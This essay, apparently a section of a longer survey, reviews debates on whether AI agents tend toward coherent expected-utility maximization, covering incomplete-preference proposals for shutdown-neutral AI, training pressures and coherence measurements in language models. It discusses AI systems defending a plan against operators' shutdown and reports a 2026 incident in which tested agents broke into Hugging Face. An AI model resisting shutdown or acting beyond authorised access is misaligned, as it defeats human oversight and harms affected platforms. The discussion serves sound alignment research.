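Several critics replied that few people had ever claimed what Thornley denies. Shah thinks that any plain-English summary of a theorem will omit some assumptions, so leaving out completeness isn't much of an error. Another critic pointed out that a powerful AI could violate the axioms only on one trivial matter that never comes up. Strictly speaking, no utility function would represent its preferences, but that shouldn't reassure anyone.

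Thornley can cite people who did make the claim, such as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2007 that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only if a utility function can represent its preferences. The critics are right, however, that one trivial gap would change very little. Thornley is more interested in large gaps that designers create on purpose. He has proposed building AI systems that have no preference between histories in which they shut down at different times, but have ordinary preferences between histories in which they shut down at the same time. The hope is that such a system would do useful work without spending resources on hastening or preventing its own shutdown, but this could work only if the gaps last.

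### Would an agent close its own gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that gaps tend not to last. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example the members are John and David, who have to share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
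|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so together they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

They could do better with a contract. Suppose they expect, over many evenings, ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and twenty chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto entirely, and David gives up his with probability one half. On average, ten pizzas go from mushroom to anchovy and ten go from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, and ten mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which both like better. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences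 has an incentive to complete them, and that only utility maximizers are stable.

They acknowledge some weak points. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. The two are also oddly short-sighted when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza to swap it for a better one. But they look far ahead when they sign the contract.

Thornley's answer concentrates on this short-sightedness. If the agent can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it can accept both swaps without any contract and keep its gap. If it can't see this, it doesn't know that it has missed anything, so it has no motive to change its preferences. He concedes that a far-sighted designer or training process might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but even then there isn't always something to gain. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing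 B would have let it trade up to an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would have let it trade up to an improved B. Its chance of missing an improvement is

$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever *p* is. Fixing the agent's choice in advance helps only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other. In practice it often will be, so this is a limit on Wentworth and Lorell's argument and not a refutation.

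Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position with a more general proof. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans and chooses any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that combines this rule with backward induction avoids dominated strategies, even under uncertainty.

Wentworth had also suggested that a rule of this sort gradually completes an agent's preferences, because each choice rules out later ones. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay, and it might choose water next time. Petersen also proves that if an agent doesn't know which choices lie ahead, its preferences don't become any more complete unless new options appear.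 If they do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much more complete its preferences can become.

Wentworth objects that this doesn't settle the question about shutdown. The mule could go to either destination before it sets off, but afterwards it behaves just like a mule that prefers hay. An AI system that arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button might likewise defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that incomplete preferences alone are not enough, and relies on further conditions in Thornley's proposal to prevent this. So agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, at least when they can plan ahead, but it is much less certain that this incompleteness would make them easy to switch off.

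### Where the argument from exploitation fails

The philosopher Adam Bales, writing in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023, divides the argument into three claims and rejects all of them. The first is that an agent which violates any of the axioms is open to exploitation. Unlike Thornley, Bales accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he argues that an agent can violate continuity without being exploitable. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss.

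The second claim is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales doubts that complete immunity would be worth the effort. A system loses nothing if nobody exploits its incoherence, and people could still take advantage of a coherent system by lying to it or threatening it. The effort needed to make a system perfectly coherent could go into improving it in other ways, and exact maximization can require an impossible amount of computation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, although this can give them cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

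An AI system that designs its own successor might also have a reason to pass on a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C, and would pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it would regard that as paying for something worse.

Bales's third target is the claim that it would be useful to know that an AI system maximizes expected utility. He agrees with Shah that any behaviour fits this description unless we know something about the utility function. He thinks a weaker argument could still work, namely that pressure to make AI systems competent may push them closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. To predict what such systems would do, we would still need independent evidence about what they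 value, perhaps from studying how current methods shape the systems they produce.

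## Whether reasons or training push AI agents towards coherence

Two kinds of pressure could make an AI system more coherent. Under normative pressure, the system notices that its preferences conflict and revises them because it thinks it ought to. Under selection pressure, training or competition favours systems that behave coherently, whatever they think they ought to do. Kolodny's arguments bear directly on normative pressure, but selection pressure could be strong even if all his arguments are correct.

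### Would an incoherent agent see a reason to change?

Katja Grace doubts that an incoherent agent must have a reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will sell an apple for $1 and then pay $2 to get it back, so a trader can take a dollar from it on every round. The agent considers each trade fair, even though an observer sees that it is losing money.

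The agent's valuations also imply that one apple is as good as two, because one apple is worth $2 and so are two apples at $1 each. By repeating steps like this, the agent can move between any two combinations of apples and dollars without making a trade it thinks is bad. The problem also affects other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two.

Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that can value anything at any amount can justify making its preferences less coherent as easily as it can justify making them more coherent. She isn't sure that incoherence always has this result. She also observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. To apply the argument to AI, someone would have to explain what makes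 people more coherent and why it would do the same to a machine.

Kolodny's distinction between reasons and attitudes suggests a partial answer, though this is an inference, since "Why Be Rational?" doesn't discuss prices or trades. Grace's puzzle depends on treating the agent's valuations as the source of its reasons, so that valuing the apple at $2 gives it a reason to pay $2. This is close to the bootstrapping that Kolodny finds absurd. If reasons are facts that count in favour of a response, the agent can look past its valuations to the fact that it has the same apple and a dollar less, which is a reason to stop if it had a good use for the dollar.

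On this view, the agent has no reason to reconcile its two prices just because they conflict. It may have an ordinary reason not to waste money, but how much that matters depends on what the agent values and which trades it is offered. If nobody ever offers to trade apples at those prices, the agent loses no money from the conflict. Even if someone does, the agent could keep both prices and protect itself by refusing to buy back anything it has just sold. And if it does want a single price, it would have to find out what apples are good for, because coherence alone gives it no basis for choosing between $1 and $2.

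Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, attributes to Kolodny the view that coherence is irrelevant to good first-personal deliberation, and that people deliberating should care only about their reasons or evidence. An AI system that deliberated well by this standard would think about the missing dollar, not about coherence or the axioms of utility theory.

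Self-correction of this sort would probably be patchy. The agent would remove conflicts that caused losses it could notice, and would have little reason to look for others. A very capable agent might prefer to remove conflicts throughout its preferences, since it can't foresee every trade. But its reason for doing so would again be an ordinary one, which it would have to weigh against the effort and the risk of losing preferences it has good reason to keep.

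### AI systems have designers

Kolodny also rejects the idea that being rational means functioning as designed, partly because nobody designed people. This part of his objection doesn't apply to AI systems, which people do design. Someone might therefore say that a shopping assistant that sells an apple for $1 and buys it back for $2 is malfunctioning, like a till that adds up wrongly.

This supports coherence only as far as the designers want it. Thornley's proposed systems are meant to have a preferential gap between histories in which they shut down at different times. If such a system completed its preferences, it would become more coherent by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it would also be malfunctioning. A malfunction gives the people responsible for a system a reason to fix it, but it doesn't follow that the system has a reason to fix itself.

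Developers produce most of a modern system's behaviour by training, which gives the system dispositions to respond in some ways rather than others. Kolodny's *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) discusses dispositions and what he calls the "Myth of Formal Coherence", the idea that some requirements demand only that people's beliefs and intentions be formally coherent. In his work from this period, he holds that there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes. In his view, people who respond correctly to those reasons generally end up with attitudes that fit together, which creates the illusion that coherence itself was required.

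If something similar holds for AI, developers who train a system to respond well to evidence and to its users' needs will get a good deal of coherence as a by-product. They might also have reasons to train for coherence directly, for instance because their customers would otherwise lose money, but those would be the developers' reasons, not the system's. Broome's patient ought to take a drug but has no reason to be unsteady. Similarly, it could be good for a system to have a coherent disposition even if the system has no reason to be coherent on a particular occasion.

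### Grace's force towards goals

Grace's 2021 essay for AI Impacts treats coherence arguments as descriptions of incentives. These incentives can affect the agent itself, the people or processes that produce it, or its chances in competition with other agents. She sets aside her doubt about self-correction to work through the case where an agent reforms itself, and she expects the other two cases to be similar.

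She is replying to Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. She thinks this shows only that coherence doesn't completely rule out any behaviour. Pressure towards coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely than the rest.

Grace also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In one of her examples, an AI assistant agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evenings only. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest, so the assistant's choices can look coherent. But suppose the assistant is really driven by a preference for the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next. Then it has a conflict, and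 resolving that conflict will change what it does.

This depends on the assistant having preferences that are more than a summary of its behaviour. To make the idea plausible, Grace describes two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second to move once the couple settles the argument.

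Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on AI Impacts' essay that nobody has explained what such internal preferences are in a real agent. He compared expected utility to the "health points" that game characters lose when hurt. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they take enough damage, but an engineer wouldn't learn how livers work by trying to build an artificial one with as many health points as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that this would be useful, but not that it would help anyone design a liver. His objection therefore counts more against using utility functions to explain how an AI system thinks than against using them to predict that it will waste less money.

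Grace then argues that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is willing to swap a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to want some exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will keep roughly its original preferences and pursue them with less waste. Similarly, a company that cycled through three chief executives with different priorities would get more done if it kept one of them.

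Shah accepted most of this once he and Grace had separated two claims. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed with the first claim, that coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to move towards strongly having them. He was less sure of the second, that an intelligent agent weakly has goals. His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which he doubted anyone could accurately describe as caring about things. The summary page from AI Impacts attaches the same condition to its prediction: "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

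The strength of this force is unclear. Grace points out that after hundreds of thousands of years, people still make incoherent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions about gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. She adds that this may be a poor guide to AI, because computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

The pressure can also come from the owner's preferences rather than the system's own. Suppose an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the owner's AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be perfectly coherent, since its preferences can depend on the day. But the owner and the AI together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the AI.

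### What does training select for?

Yudkowsky made a more specific case for selection pressure in the second half of 2026, in a comment on Shah's 2018 post. He imagines an agent with circular preferences between three fruits, like the pizza customer's. On Shah's construction, the agent would still count as coherent if it preferred histories that contain circular trades. Yudkowsky replies that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, would remove such a preference in almost any environment where later outcomes affect the score. Strategies that run in circles use up resources and so score worse. He thinks evolution has worked the same way, and that this is why most organisms behave in daily life as though they rank their desires.

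Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that this argument needs two parts. The first is a reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that such an agent, if highly competent, will do the things that worry people, such as acquiring resources. Byrnes reads Shah as saying only that the first part is necessary, and he thinks Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume it. A competent agent whose only desire was to act at random without planning would satisfy it without seeking power.

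Byrnes accepts that training can supply the missing premise. Developers already use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a system for reaching the right result. He expects future powerful AI systems to have preferences almost exclusively about outcomes, but he knows of no theorem that guarantees it. He thinks the lack of a guarantee gives people who want to build safer systems an important opportunity.

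To show how much depends on the premise, he describes a play stock market in a high-school class. The students don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they care a lot about making the prices match their favourite numbers, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players who follow coherent procedures. On this view, markets push towards coherence even if no one in them is trying to be coherent.

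The reply is convincing about the market, provided that somebody in the class wants the money. It doesn't show that the other students come to want it, since they get what they wanted even as they go broke. Training is more like the market than like the students, because it changes the system itself by weakening dispositions that score badly. So Yudkowsky is probably right that training on outcomes removes circular preferences from the behaviour it grades when they lower the score. But it has no direct effect on circular preferences that don't lower the score, and a system that reliably finishes its tasks may have no preferences about what happens after them. If developers also grade how a system does a task, for example by penalizing unauthorised steps, they are selecting for something besides outcomes.

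In support, Yudkowsky cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in shows that agents can direct many steps towards a result their developers did not intend, which would be hard for a system that kept undoing its own work. It can't show that the agents satisfy the axioms of utility theory, because an agent with preferential gaps could carry out the same attack. It also can't show that the agents would pursue the same result in other settings.

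It is also unclear whether getting better at long tasks makes a model coherent or only its individual runs. In a separate online discussion, one participant argued that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds, since any process that changed its aim every five minutes would never finish a complicated job. A sceptic found this plausible for a single run of a language model, but not for the model as a whole, which may remain a disorderly set of habits that different situations trigger. The sceptic also suggested that competence mostly requires knowing about the world, while coherence requires knowing and modifying oneself, so a system with limited computing power may have to sacrifice some of one for the other. If coherence is a property of individual runs, two copies of the same model could each work single-mindedly towards incompatible ends.

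### Measuring coherence in models

Researchers have begun to test models for coherence, though they don't all measure the same thing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

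They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*. To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability that a language model chooses *x* over *y* is Φ(*d*), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *d*. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 1, this probability is about 76%. The better the formula fits the model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

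Larger models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly sampled outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. A model that chose at random in each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

The cycle rate measures whether stated preferences between fixed outcomes are transitive. It is less informative about completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. A better test would add a small improvement to one option, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, and check whether the answers shift. The method also depends on models caring about outcomes. Shah's agent that always picks "A" would choose each outcome half the time when the researchers swapped the order, so it would appear indifferent between all the outcomes.

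The result still counts against the view that language models have no stable preferences. It is weaker evidence about why the cycles disappear. Nobody in the experiment was taking money from models with cyclic preferences, and larger models may have learned a more consistent ranking from human writing. Consistent answers also don't show that a model will act on them when given a task.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs over time. A model is coherent in this sense if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing new data, weighted by how probable it rates each outcome. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday and a 70% chance on Sunday. It would change its Sunday forecast to 80% after a wet Saturday and 50% after a dry one. Those two forecasts average 65%, so the model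 is incoherent.

Someone who knew this could offer the model a series of bets that were fair by its own predictions but together guaranteed it a loss. Under the paper's rules for betting, the largest guaranteed loss is *D*/(1 + *D*) of the model's wealth, where *D* is the distance between its current and expected future predictions. In the rain example *D* is 0.05, so the loss is about 4.8%.

The experiments concern models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for choosing data are equivalent if the model is coherent. For every approximate model studied, the formulas led to different choices on a substantial share of decisions. But how much this disagreement harmed results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. The experiments did not include language models, although Reason and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models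 also violate this kind of coherence when they learn from examples in a prompt. The finding about accuracy fits Bales's suggestion that effort put into perfect coherence might do more good elsewhere. If accuracy matters more to results than coherence does, training that grades results may improve accuracy a great deal while leaving some incoherence in place.

Developers can train for coherence rather than wait for it to emerge. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalties for beliefs and choices that break the rules of probability or utility theory. Each penalty is zero exactly when some set of probabilities or some utility function could account for the model's behaviour. A model that gave a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain would be penalised, and training would push it towards figures that add up to 100%, whether or not it saw a reason to change. But the penalties don't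 restrict which objective accounts for the behaviour, so developers would need other training signals to influence what the model pursues.
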